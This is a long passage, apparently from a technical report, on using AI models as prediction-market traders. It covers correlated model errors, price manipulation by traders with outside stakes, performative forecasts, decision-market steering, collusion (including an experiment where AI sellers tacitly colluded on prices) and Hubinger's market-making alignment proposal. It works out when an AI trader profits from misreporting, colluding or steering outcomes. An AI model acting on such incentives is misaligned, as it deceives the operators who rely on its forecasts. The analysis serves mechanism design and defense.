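The experimenters' program canceled a hostile bet whenever the correct answer's price was above a threshold. The paper reports this as attackers choosing to "self-deter" when they can see that the price is against them, but the program made the decision. With a threshold of 0.65, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2% with eight hostile agents and from 58.4% to 75.2% with nine. A real market couldn't use this rule because it requires knowing the correct answer. The rule blocked hostile bets when the market was clearly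 right and allowed them when it was wrong, including bets by hostile agents that were mistaken about the answer and so pushed the price toward the correct one. That may explain why these markets scored higher than the all-honest ones.

### Correlated errors in stronger models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

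In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how well nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their error correlation was 0.39, almost the same as between the small models above, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

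Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model fails on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the share that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. No vote among the models can get those problems right, and a market could do so only if the models held different pieces of evidence and combined them.

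For probability forecasts, the operator has to be careful about which errors it correlates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, defined as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). Spiro concludes that the models act as a single noisy forecaster, but this correlation is high even for models with separate evidence.

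In the earlier example of two independent signals that are each right 80% of the time, each model sees one signal and forecasts either 80% or 20%. Both forecasts are too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 0.64. The formula therefore counts the models as 1.2 forecasters, although each has separate evidence to add. The solution is to group the questions by whether they resolved Yes or No, subtract each model's average error in each group from its errors in that group, and correlate what remains. In this example, that correlation is zero.

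### Why different families are not enough

Choosing models from different companies is a reasonable start, but accuracy can matter more. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard formula for how often two models are both wrong:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates. If both are wrong 20% of the time, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 17% does slightly more, even if ρ stays at 0.36. When Gorbett and colleagues used one method to read true-or-false judgments from models' internal activity, pairing different families lowered the correlation by the same amount, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method, they rose slightly.

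Adding weak models for variety can make the result worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone reached 90.5%. A market has a similar problem if a weak, overconfident model trades after a strong one.

It is better to judge a model by how much it adds to those already admitted than by its accuracy alone. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that choosing the most accurate models is optimal if their errors are independent. For correlated models, its method starts with the most informative one and repeatedly adds whichever model contributes the most new information about the answer. On medical questions, five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate.

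In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to 113 Metaculus questions. They found the best team of five forecasts from a pool of five models, then removed each model in turn and found the best team without it. Grok 4 was third in accuracy, but excluding it lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. The paper gives no margins of error, and the teams were scored on the same questions used to choose them, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

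### A procedure for choosing models

1. **Collect resolved questions.** Use only questions that resolved after every candidate's training data ends, and block search results from after the forecast date. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found that the apparent advantage of frontier models over small ones fell from 35.8% to 8.9% on such questions. With 100 questions, a correlation of 0.40 has a margin of about 0.16 either way, so several hundred would be better.
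2. **Run each model alone.** Don't show it the market price, which would make its errors look more like those of the other traders. Record its score and calculate the pairwise correlations, adjusted for the outcome as above. If two models are nearly interchangeable, keep the more accurate or cheaper one.
3. **Add models one at a time.** Start with the best forecaster, then add the model that most improves the combined forecast. Fit the combining weights on older questions and score them on newer ones. Douven did this with 15 models, and the weighted forecast beat every individual model.
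4. **Test the shortlist in the market.** Run the same questions with and without each candidate, in several random trading orders. In an LMSR, an improvement of 0.02 in the final log score raises the operator's average payment by 0.02b, or 58 cents a question when b = 28.9. If the improvement isn't worth that plus the cost of running the model, leave the model out.
5. **Test specialists on their own subject.** A model with a private trial database may add nothing on most questions and a great deal on drug approvals. The operator can admit it to those markets only.
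6. **Repeat the test when a model changes.** An update can change both a model's accuracy and which other models it resembles.

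## Guarding against traders with outside stakes

The model with the best information on a question may belong to someone with a stake in the forecast. A drug company's model could have better information about an approval than any competitor's, while the company gains from a high market price on approval. The trading profit from an honest forecast then has to outweigh what the company gains from a false one.

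### What a false price costs

Suppose an LMSR trader believes r and moves the price from p₀ to p. In the form Chen and Vaughan give, it earns b ln(pᵢ/p₀ᵢ) if outcome i happens, so it expects b Σ rᵢ ln(pᵢ/p₀ᵢ). This is highest when p = r. A trader that leaves any other price gives up

b Σ rᵢ ln(rᵢ/pᵢ).

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of r from p, a standard measure of how far apart two forecasts are. The old price cancels out, so the cost of a lie depends only on the trader's belief and the price the trader leaves. The table shows this cost for a model that believes the event has a 50% chance of happening.

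| False price of Yes | Expected cost, b = 28.9 | Expected cost, b = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | $0.1 | $0.5 |
| 0.60 | $0.6 | $2.0 |
| 0.80 | $6.4 | $22.3 |
| 0.95 | $24.0 | $83.0 |
| 0.99 | $46.7 | $161.4 |

When b = 100, a model that believes 50% and trades last gives up $22.3 in expected profit by leaving the price at 0.80 instead of 0.50, so any larger outside gain makes the lie worthwhile. Small lies cost almost nothing, so even a small stake in the final price will distort it a little. If the model's owner gains 20 cents for every percentage point on the final price, the model does best by leaving it at 0.55 when b = 100, and at 0.66 when b = 28.9.

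A later trader that still believes the probability is 50% expects to earn the same $22.3 by moving the price back from 0.80. The false price therefore survives only if the manipulator trades last, or if the traders after it are short of money or take the price as evidence. The operator can defend against this simply by keeping the trading order random and secret. With ten models, a manipulator has a one-in-ten chance of being last. If any later trader would fully reverse its trade, the outside gain has to exceed $223 for manipulation to be worthwhile. If the model can tell that it is last, the gain only has to exceed $22.3.

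### Can manipulators improve the forecast?

The profit from correcting false prices can attract better-informed traders. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models this by adding a trader who wants the price near a target of its own to a standard financial market model. When the other traders are uncertain about the target, its average value has no effect on prices, and more uncertainty about it can make prices more accurate on average. The blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* explains that manipulators' trades act as noise because they are unrelated to the true value, and noise makes it more profitable to be informed. In an LMSR with b = 100, if a manipulator pushes a correct price of 0.50 to 0.80, the expected profit from correcting it would pay for more than 400 searches at 5 cents each.

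The argument works only if informed traders can recognize a false price and afford to correct it. Laboratory results differ on how often this happens. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues) describes an experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in which half the subjects earned more if prices were high. Those subjects tried to raise prices, but the others counteracted them, and prices were no less accurate. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) presents laboratory evidence against the view that markets are robust to manipulation. The manipulators in that study were well funded and aimed only to mislead observers.

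The largest field test found that the effects of price manipulation fade slowly. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly raised the price by five percentage points, lowered it by five or left it alone in each of 817 markets on Manifold. The gap between the raised and lowered markets started at 10 points and was still 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 points after 60 days. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. After a week, 33% of the shock had disappeared in markets with at least the median number of traders, compared with 17% in the rest. A smaller follow-up in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars gave broadly similar results.

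These were small shocks in thinly traded markets, and each trade in the main experiment cost at most about $2. Correcting a five-point error in an LMSR with b = 100 also pays only about 50 cents. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a much larger shock would have been less persuasive.

Their simulations show a risk for AI traders in particular. About 40% of a shock disappeared when traders ignored the price and kept their own beliefs, but none of it did when they fully adopted the price as their belief. Models must treat the price as evidence to combine what they know, but an operator that tells them to do so also makes them easier to mislead. A sensible precaution is to record each model's forecast before it sees the price. If one trade moves the price by 30 points and no other model's private forecast is near the new level, the operator should find out why, since the trader may have a private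 database or an outside stake.

### Stakes that the other traders know about

An outside stake does less damage if it is public. Chen, Gao and colleagues study an LMSR with two traders. The first to trade gains from a high final price, and the second then trades once. Their example is a vaccine maker that trades in a market that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to decide how much flu vaccine to buy.

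In the earlier example, two traders, Alice and Bob, each have an independent indicator that is right 80% of the time, and the market has b = 100 and opens at 0.50. Now Alice's owner receives $250 times the final price. If Alice has bad news but convinces Bob it is good, the expected final price rises from 0.20 to 0.64, which is worth $110 to her owner. Moving the price to 0.80 instead of 0.20 costs her only $83, so lying is profitable and Bob can't trust a price of 0.80. Moving it to just above 0.86 would cost her more than the $110 the lie is worth. If her news is good, she can therefore prove it by moving the price that far, which costs her only $1.3 more than stopping at 0.80. Bob then believes her, adds his own evidence and leaves the correct final price.

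This outcome is an equilibrium, but in other equilibria Alice makes the same trade whatever she knows, so the market loses her information. For some combinations of information and stakes, no fully revealing equilibrium exists. Chen, Gao and colleagues also prove that Bob cannot trust Alice's trades when he is unsure whether she has a stake and the possible stake is large. The operator should therefore require each model's provider to declare its interests, and should share the declarations with the other traders.

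A stake in the event is different from a stake in the price. If a risk-neutral model cannot influence the event, its best trade does not depend on what its owner gains from an approval. A risk-averse model will use the market as insurance, buying No shares because they pay off when the owner is worse off. Suppose its risk tolerance is $100 and its owner gains $50 if the drug wins approval. If the model believes the chance of approval is 50%, it will trade as if the chance were 38%.

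The operator could also compensate traders for what they lose outside the market by forecasting honestly. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops payment rules of this kind for experts who care which decision a forecast leads to. In a market, the decision can change with every new forecast. In the extreme case, the decision maker pays each displaced expert everything it loses, which removes the motive to lie but may be very expensive. The operator must also know how much each trader has at stake, and if it does, excluding the trader may be cheaper.

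### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even a model with no outside stake can have a reason to misreport if people react to its forecast. For example, a published forecast of a bank run may lead depositors to withdraw their money. Researchers call this performative prediction. Let f(p) be the probability of the event after the operator publishes p. An honest forecast is then a fixed point, where f(p) = p.

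Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that proper scoring rules generally don't lead forecasters to fixed points. For a yes-or-no question, let R(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster, the same function as the penalty behind the cost function. The slope of the expected score with respect to the report is

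R″(p)(f(p) − p) + R′(p)f′(p).

At a fixed point, the first part is zero. The second part, the benefit of making the event easier to predict, is zero only if the forecast has no influence there or R is flat.

Suppose f(p) = 0.6 + 0.4(p − 0.6), so the honest forecast is 60%. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster does best by reporting 80%, after which the event happens 68% of the time. Its expected Brier score improves from 0.240 to 0.232. The gain is small, but the published forecast is wrong by 12 points. With several fixed points, the forecaster also prefers some to others. In one of the paper's examples, forecasts of a bank run at 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling, and the quadratic score rewards a forecast of 10% or 90% more than one of 60%.

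For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that keep the error as small as the operator likes, given a limit on the forecast's influence, but the resulting incentives are very uneven. If f has a slope of at most 0.5 and the operator wants errors below about 0.7 percentage points, their rule penalizes a given error about 360 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. They prove that any rule with such a guarantee has this kind of unevenness, and that with three or more outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the quadratic score produced an average error of 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the report and the true probabilities.

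A market changes the incentive because a trader's profit is the score of the price it leaves minus the score of the price it found. If people react to the price it leaves, R′(p) in the formula becomes R′(p) − R′(p₀), which is the number of Yes shares it has bought (net of No shares). A trader with many Yes shares gains from making the event more likely, but one that finds the price already at the fixed point has no shares and no reason to move it. In a quadratic market that opens at 0.50, with f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2(p − 0.6), traders who each expect their own price to be final would leave 0.633, 0.589 and then 0.604. These prices converge on the fixed point, 0.6, but if the slope of f were above one-third, each trader would overshoot it by more than the last.

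Oesterheld and colleagues find that market prices are close to fixed points when each trader has little weight. An LMSR meets this condition only if its liquidity parameter b is large compared with the models' balances. If the operator can keep the forecast private until the event is over, that is simpler.

### Traders who can change the outcome

Some traders can influence the event they are betting on. A coding agent that bets on whether a project will finish on time may also be working on the project. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models the extreme case, in which two traders control the outcome between them. The two traders, Alice and Bob, each have a private signal of 0 or 1. They trade in turn, starting from a price of 0.50, and then each casts a vote of 0 or 1. The security pays the average of the two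 votes.

If Alice raises the price, she holds Yes shares and will vote 1. Bob can push the price to 1 and vote 1 as well, or sell until the price is 0.50 and vote 0. In an LMSR, his profits are

- −b ln p if he joins her
- ½b ln(0.5/p) + ½b ln(0.5/(1 − p)) if he opposes her

where p is the price Alice left. The two are equal at p = 0.80, and below that Bob joins her. When Bob is likely to trade, Alice therefore moves the price to 0.80 (or to 0.20, with both then voting 0). With b = 100, she earns $47.0 and Bob earns $22.3, which together is the whole subsidy. The final price is perfectly accurate, but only because the traders arranged the outcome to fit their bets. If Bob unexpectedly fails to trade, the price stays at 0.80 and is not a real forecast.

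When Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice has to predict his vote, and her price becomes informative. In one of the paper's examples with a quadratic rule, this happens only if Bob stays away more than 95% of the time.

Most traders have less control over the event than Alice and Bob, and the operator can estimate how strongly that control tempts them to influence it. A model that raises the price in an LMSR from 0.50 to 0.80 with b = 100 holds 138.6 Yes shares, so increasing the event's probability by 10 points is worth $13.86 to it. If the model could do that for less than $13.86, the operator should limit its position or ask for its forecast without letting it trade.

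### Forecasts that choose an action

Operators often want to know what would happen under each of several actions so that they can pick the best. They can run a decision market, which has a separate market for each action. When they take an action, they cancel the trades in all the other markets.

Suppose a company wants the launch plan with the best chance of success. Plan A has a 50% chance and plan B has a 25% chance. The market for A stands at 0.50, which is right, and the market for B stands at 0.40, which is too high. With b = 100, a trader that knows all this could lower B to 0.25. The company would then choose A and cancel the trade, so the trader would earn nothing. If the trader also lowers A to 0.20, the company chooses B, and the trader expects to earn $5.0 on its correct forecast for B. Its false forecast for A costs nothing, because the company cancels those trades. (A later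 trader could correct A at a profit, so this works best for whoever trades last.)

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent a single expert from misreporting to steer a decision maker that always takes the best-looking action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes a remedy that Chen, Kash and colleagues found in 2011, which is to give every action some chance of being taken. If the operator takes action a with probability d and multiplies the payments in that market by 1/d, a trader's expected profit from the market no longer depends on d, so the trader can't increase that profit by steering the choice.

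This remedy requires the operator to commit to taking bad actions occasionally. If the operator takes the worst plan 1% of the time, it must multiply payments in that plan's market by 100, which raises the market's maximum loss from $69 to about $6,900. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to a sufficiently bad action and may not know the exact probability that they will choose each action.

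### Scoring predictors against one another

Hudson's own solution needs at least two predictors but doesn't require the operator to choose actions at random. Each predictor reports a probability forecast for every action. The operator takes the action with the most attractive forecast from any predictor. Each predictor then receives its proper score for that action minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero.

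The theorem is that in every equilibrium, the operator takes the best action and all predictors report honestly about it. The proof starts from the fact that every predictor's expected payment in equilibrium is zero, and then rules out two kinds of lie:

- **Overstating a bad action so that the operator takes it.** Another predictor could tell the truth about that action without changing the choice, and would expect a positive payment.
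- **Understating the best action.** Another predictor could report it honestly, which would make the operator take it, and would again expect a positive payment.

In the example, suppose one model reports 20% for plan A and another reports the true 50%. The company chooses A. With log scores multiplied by 100, the first model expects to lose $22.3 to the second.

Hudson also proves that, among rules that are symmetric across actions, outcomes and predictors, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this. Predictors have no strict incentive to be honest about actions the operator doesn't take. To get accurate forecasts for those too, the operator can randomize its choice of action, but with two or more predictors it can leave out any action it would never accept.

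The main assumption is that all predictors know the true probabilities, which rules out the private information that a market exists to collect. Hudson leaves the case of predictors with different information to future work and tests the idea only in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and a neural network that set the true probabilities. The predictors' training took into account how their forecasts affected the choice of action. With ordinary scoring, their accuracy across all actions first rose and then fell sharply, while the decision maker's results leveled off. With zero-sum scoring, both kept improving. In a second test, zero-sum training on two slightly different forecasts from the same model also removed manipulation that the model had already learned, and did so faster than training that only removed the incentive to manipulate.

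Because a subsidized market is not zero-sum, its traders can profit as a group. Their combined profit is the final forecast's score minus the opening forecast's, so it depends on how wrong the opening price was for the action the operator takes. In the launch example, traders can together earn nothing in the market for A but $5.0 in the market for B, so they gain as a group if the company chooses B, the worse plan. Removing the subsidy would also remove the reward for research. Under Hudson's zero-sum rule, equally informed predictors expect to earn nothing beyond a flat fee. An operator that has to choose an action can use zero-sum scoring when its models have much the same information, but theory better supports randomizing when they have different private evidence.

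### Collusion and extra accounts

The market scoring rule gives colluding traders no direct way to raise their combined profit. If one member of a coalition moves the price from p₀ to p₁ and another moves it from p₁ to p₂, the intermediate scores cancel. Together they earn s(p₂) − s(p₀), the same amount one trader would earn by moving the price from p₀ to p₂. The coalition therefore does best by pooling its information and moving the price to the resulting forecast, which is what the operator wants. With the two noisy indicators, Alice and Bob expect a combined profit of $31.9 whether or not they collude.

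Collusion can even improve the forecast. In the earlier exclusive-or bet, neither trader has a reason to trade alone, but together they know the answer and can earn $69.3 by revealing it.

Because the scores cancel, a trader also gains nothing by splitting its trade between several accounts. But extra accounts help it get around other rules. A second account gives it a second balance and, where each model may trade only once, a second turn. If the order is random, it also improves the chance of trading early. Suppose two models have the same evidence, worth $19.3 to whichever trades first. Each has an even chance of going first and expects $9.6. If one of them enters under two names, its chance rises to two-thirds and it expects $12.9. Conitzer (2012), in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, proposes a "Shapley value" mechanism that has the same weakness. It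 pays each participant its average contribution over all possible orders. An operator that uses random turns should therefore verify who runs each model and give each provider a fixed number of places.

Collusion is more harmful when it removes competition. If models with overlapping information agree to wait, none risks losing its profit to a rival, and the operator may not get a useful forecast until the last round. A shared outside goal is worse, because ten accounts can split the $22.3 cost of a false price and none will correct the others. Hudson's predictors have the same problem, since their payments can't stop them from steering the operator toward an action they all prefer for other reasons. In either case, the operator needs at least one independent model, and in a market that model needs enough money and a late turn.

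### Evidence that AI models collude

Language models can learn to avoid competition without communicating. In an October 2026 experiment, reported in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee had four AI sellers set prices for 200 rounds. Lee told them to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation, and measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit they captured.

| Models in the market | Share of the gap captured |
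|---|---|
| Four Claude sellers | 79% |
| Four Gemini sellers | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek sellers | 24% |
| Four GPT sellers | −15% |
| One of each | 2% |

Rather than competing, the GPT sellers mostly drifted to prices above the monopoly level, which drove customers away. Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion, since two Claude and two Gemini sellers together captured 92%. The sellers were the companies' cheapest models, with reasoning off or set to a minimum, so stronger models may behave differently.

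A seller benefits when its rivals keep their prices high, whereas a prediction market trader that leaves a wrong price uncorrected gives the next trader a chance to profit, so findings about sellers are not evidence about prediction markets. The closest parallel among traders is an unspoken agreement to delay trading, which Lee's experiment did not test.

Lee describes another 2026 experiment, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which telling models not to collude did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. The research on pricing therefore suggests that an operator should have its program assign the turns and check identities, rather than rely on a prompt that asks models to compete.

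## Settling questions whose answer is never observed

Every payment rule described so far depends on an observed outcome, but the operator can't always observe one. Nobody will observe whether a rejected drug would have saved lives, and a question about the year 2100 will resolve too late for anyone to be paid. Other answers are too expensive to find. In these cases the operator has to pay traders according to a substitute, such as a later forecast, a person's opinion or an AI model's verdict. Traders will predict the substitute, so their forecasts are useful only if the substitute follows the truth.

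### Paying on the market's own price

The simplest substitute is the final price. Suppose each Yes share in an LMSR pays r dollars and each No share pays 1 − r, where r is the final price of Yes. A trader that moves the price from p₀ to p earns

b [r ln(p/p₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))].

If the trade doesn't affect r, the trader does best by setting p to the value of r it expects, so it is forecasting the other traders' behavior, whatever it believes about the question.

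The last trader sets r itself, so its profit is b times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of its price from the previous one. That profit is highest when the trader moves the price to 0 or 1. With b = 100 and a price of 0.80, the last trader can earn up to $22.3 by pushing the price to 1, or $160.9 by pushing it to 0. It will choose 0 even if it is sure the answer is Yes. Markets that settle on an asset's price at a fixed time create a similar incentive. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, cites evidence consistent with price manipulation just before short-duration Bitcoin markets settled.

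Paying the last trader a flat fee removes this temptation, but the market can still settle on an arbitrary price. Suppose every trader expects a final price of 0.70. The first trader moves the price there from 0.50 and earns $8.2, and the others leave it there and earn nothing. No trader gains by deviating, because the rest would return the price to 0.70. The same would be true if every trader expected 0.20.

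People respond to such incentives in the same way. Lehmann (2025) reviews more than 25 payment rules for unverifiable answers in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and finds the evidence for them sparse and weak. When a rule rewards two people for giving an image the same label, someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx is better off writing "lynx", because the other person is more likely to write that. In a 2014 experiment on a more sophisticated rule, participants soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than honest ones, while a group that received a fixed payment stayed more truthful. The game was simple and repeated many times, which made coordination easy.

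### Paying on a better-informed forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, keep this payment formula but change who sets r and who receives the payment:

1. Traders report one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and reports only once.
2. After each report, the market closes with probability α.
3. The last forecast becomes r. The last k traders, including the one that set r, receive a flat fee, and all the others receive the payment above.

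No trader knows whether its report will be the last, so the trader that sets r has the same reason to be honest as everyone else.

The design works because an honest trader cannot predict which way later evidence will move an honest forecast. The trader expects r to equal its own belief on average, so it maximizes its expected payment by reporting that belief. However, a false report can influence r. In one of the paper's examples, the price is 0.50, and the first trader's evidence will lead it to believe either 49% or 99%. The second trader has almost no evidence of its own, so if the first trader believes 49% but reports 99%, the second will believe the report and also report about 99%. With b = 100, the first trader would earn about 2 cents by being honest and about $64 by lying.

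The gap of k reports is there to prevent this. If enough traders with independent evidence report in between, they largely undo the effect of a lie. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a false report can shift the expected value of r by at most

¼ [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] (1 − δ)ᵏ.

Here η is the lowest probability of any signal given the true answer, and 1 − δ measures the overlap between the signals seen when the answer is Yes and those seen when it is No. For the noisy indicators from earlier, which are right 80% of the time, η is 0.2 and 1 − δ is 0.8. The limit is then 0.94 × 0.8ᵏ, or 0.10 for k = 10.

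Honesty can be the most profitable strategy before the influence of a lie gets that small. For the same indicators, the paper's formula gives k = 6 later reports. One would be too few at some prices. With one later report, a price of 0.01 and b = 100, a trader with bad news would expect $2.0 from pretending its news was good and $0.4 from honesty. With six, it would expect to lose $1.1 by lying. The formula does not depend on the current price, but direct calculation shows that six reports are too few at a price of 0.0001. An operator should therefore keep prices within limits such as 0.01 and 0.99.

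The paper's rule of thumb for scoring about ten traders per question is to set α to 1/(10 + k), or 1/16 when k = 6. The market then receives 16 reports on average, and each trader that reports has a 32% chance of receiving only the flat fee.

If the market opens at 0.50, the operator still loses at most b ln 2 plus the flat fees, because all the scored traders face the same r. This limit would no longer hold if, to pay traders sooner, the operator scored each one against the report k places later. When k is even, traders could alternate between reports of 0 and 1 and each earn an unlimited amount.

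Uninformative equilibria still exist, but no one except the first trader earns anything in them, so they are unattractive to an individual trader, though less so to a coalition. Unlike in an ordinary market, colluding traders can profit without knowing anything about the question. They can agree to push the price to almost 1 and share up to $69.3 when b = 100.

### Whether AI models meet the assumptions

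The proof that honesty is an equilibrium needs five assumptions:

- Traders are rational and risk-neutral, and all of them know this.
- They start from the same probabilities and know that they do.
- Different signals always lead to different forecasts.
- Signals are independent given the true answer.
- Every signal carries at least some minimum amount of information, and none is close to conclusive.

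Training can make a model roughly risk-neutral, and models trained on similar data may start from similar probabilities. But shared training also undermines the independence assumption, which matters most here. If models have learned the same misconception, later reports will repeat it instead of correcting it. The correlated errors described earlier also make it hard to find 16 models with independent evidence for each question.

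Suppose ten models misread the same press release and hold the price at 0.95. An eleventh finds the correct answer, No, and moves the price to 0.10. With b = 100, the eleventh loses $199 if later models ignore its trade and return the price to 0.95. It would have earned $289 in a market that paid on the real outcome. A well-informed model that expects to be in the minority therefore has a reason to hide what it knows.

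*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) praises the design but warns that the last trader has great power and that traders with different starting beliefs pose a problem. It also argues that the design would probably be hard to run with open entry, because one owner with many accounts could supply both the scored reports and the final one. Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments and suggest averaging several reference forecasts, which would reduce the effect of a single bad one.

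The closest experimental evidence comes from a method called reciprocal scoring. In the experiment Lehmann describes, 1,284 people made forecasts on ten tasks. Some were told that they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of a team of superforecasters. This group was significantly more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy, and slightly but not significantly less accurate than people scored on real outcomes. The superforecasters were themselves scored on real outcomes, so the result supports using a reference that is known to be good, but doesn't show that a group can safely score itself.

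When an answer can be found, but only at great expense, checking questions at random is safer than any of these designs. Lehmann notes that proper scoring keeps its incentives even if answers are only sometimes verified. An operator could check 5% of its questions and multiply the payments on those by 20, as in a decision market with randomized actions. This works if traders are risk-neutral and can't tell which questions will be checked. With b = 28.9, the operator could lose up to $400 on a checked question, but its worst-case average loss across all questions would still be $20.

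### Predicting what a person will finally believe

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) substitutes a person's considered opinion for the outcome. The proposal trains two models on questions that a person will judge. The first, which Hubinger compares to a market maker, predicts the probability that the person will say yes at the end of the procedure. The second supplies arguments and receives a larger reward the further each argument moves the first model's prediction.

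Suppose the question is whether a drug trial was well designed, and the predictor starts at 0.60. The arguer points out that the two groups received different doses, and the prediction falls to 0.30. The arguer then shows that the difference was part of the published protocol, and the prediction rises to 0.55. When no further argument changes the prediction, the person reads everything and gives a probability. Training rewards the predictor for being close to that probability at every step, so it should learn to anticipate the arguments. The developer then keeps the predictor and discards the arguer.

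This "market maker" is a trained model with no cost function, no shares to sell and no bound on its losses, so the guarantees of the LMSR don't apply to it. The method is analogous to a market where a trader can change the event it bets on. Such a trader profits most by moving the event's probability as far as possible from the current price. A stable price therefore suggests that no available action would change the probability much. In Hubinger's version, the actions are arguments and the event is the person's final answer.

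Hubinger's main reason for the design is that both models need to care only about the current step. An arguer that planned ahead could reveal its evidence in small pieces, or alternate between arguments for and against to collect a reward for each swing. Katja Grace's earlier proposal to pay a liar whenever its information changes the buyer's mind had the same weakness. Hubinger argues that single-step incentives are an advantage because they are easier to verify. An overseer only has to detect whether a model is planning over several steps, not how far ahead.

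Hubinger compares the design with AI safety via debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Debate brings out the best arguments for those two answers, while the arguer in this design can raise any argument that would change the person's mind. The arguer can also question a saved copy of the model that made an earlier argument, which should help it expose lies.

### The objections and Hubinger's replies

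The comments on the post raise several serious problems, one of which is that the person has to verify the whole case. Suppose the task is to add N numbers, and the person can check the sum of only two at a time. In a debate, each side can challenge the half of the list where it thinks the other made a mistake, so the transcript grows with log N. Here, the transcript would have to grow with N. For a million numbers, a debate would take roughly 20 steps, compared with a million here.

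Hubinger replied that an argument could cite the predictor's own answers to smaller questions. When summing a list of numbers, for example, the person can check a list of one number directly. If the predictor is right about every shorter list, the person only has to add its answers for the two halves, so by induction it is right about every list. The commenter objected that this makes the person trust answers that nobody has checked. Two wrong answers could support each other, as when "2 + 5 = 8" and "8 − 5 = 2" are each used to justify the other. Hubinger agreed that the person must break questions into ones that really are smaller. This is easy for sums, but for other questions it is often unclear which ones are smaller, so the objection seems to hold for most of what an operator would want to ask.

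Training might also never converge. For example, the person might have to estimate the number of heads in a row of coins while able to inspect only one coin at a time, counting each unseen coin as half a head. Revealing a random coin then moves the estimate by 0.5. If the predictor always gave the true total, the arguer could never earn anything, so it does better with a strategy that keeps the predictor uncertain. Hubinger answered that an arguer that considers its effect on the predictor's training is not myopic in the intended sense. When the commenter asked how to train an arguer that doesn't consider this effect, Hubinger suggested standard myopic training plus tools for inspecting the model's reasoning, but said it was "still pretty unknown" whether this would work.

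The most basic objection is that an opinion can be stable and wrong. One commenter imagined a first argument that manipulates the person into ignoring all later ones. Another asked what would happen if someone in 1690 had to judge whether liberal democracy was a good idea, a question people still haven't settled. Hubinger accepted that some false arguments might remain more convincing than any true one, and could not say how the predictor would handle questions that take longer to settle than those in its training. Even if training succeeds completely, the operator gets a forecast of a person's opinion after hearing the arguments, and how close that opinion is to the truth depends on the person.

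### A test with prompted models

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested a simplified version without training or human judges. One copy of a model gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. A second copy argued for whatever would change that probability most, and the first then revised its answer. This continued until there were ten judgments or the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The test used 16 models on five sets of questions with known answers. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the first answer to the last, in percentage points.

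| Question set | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

The gains behind these averages vary widely between models. Llama's gain on TruthfulQA comes mostly from its 70-billion-parameter model, which improved by 17.0 points, while the other three improved by 1.0 on average. Both of OpenAI's open-weight models lost accuracy on four of the five sets. Mid-sized Qwen models gained most, and Gho and colleagues suggest that larger models had less room to improve.

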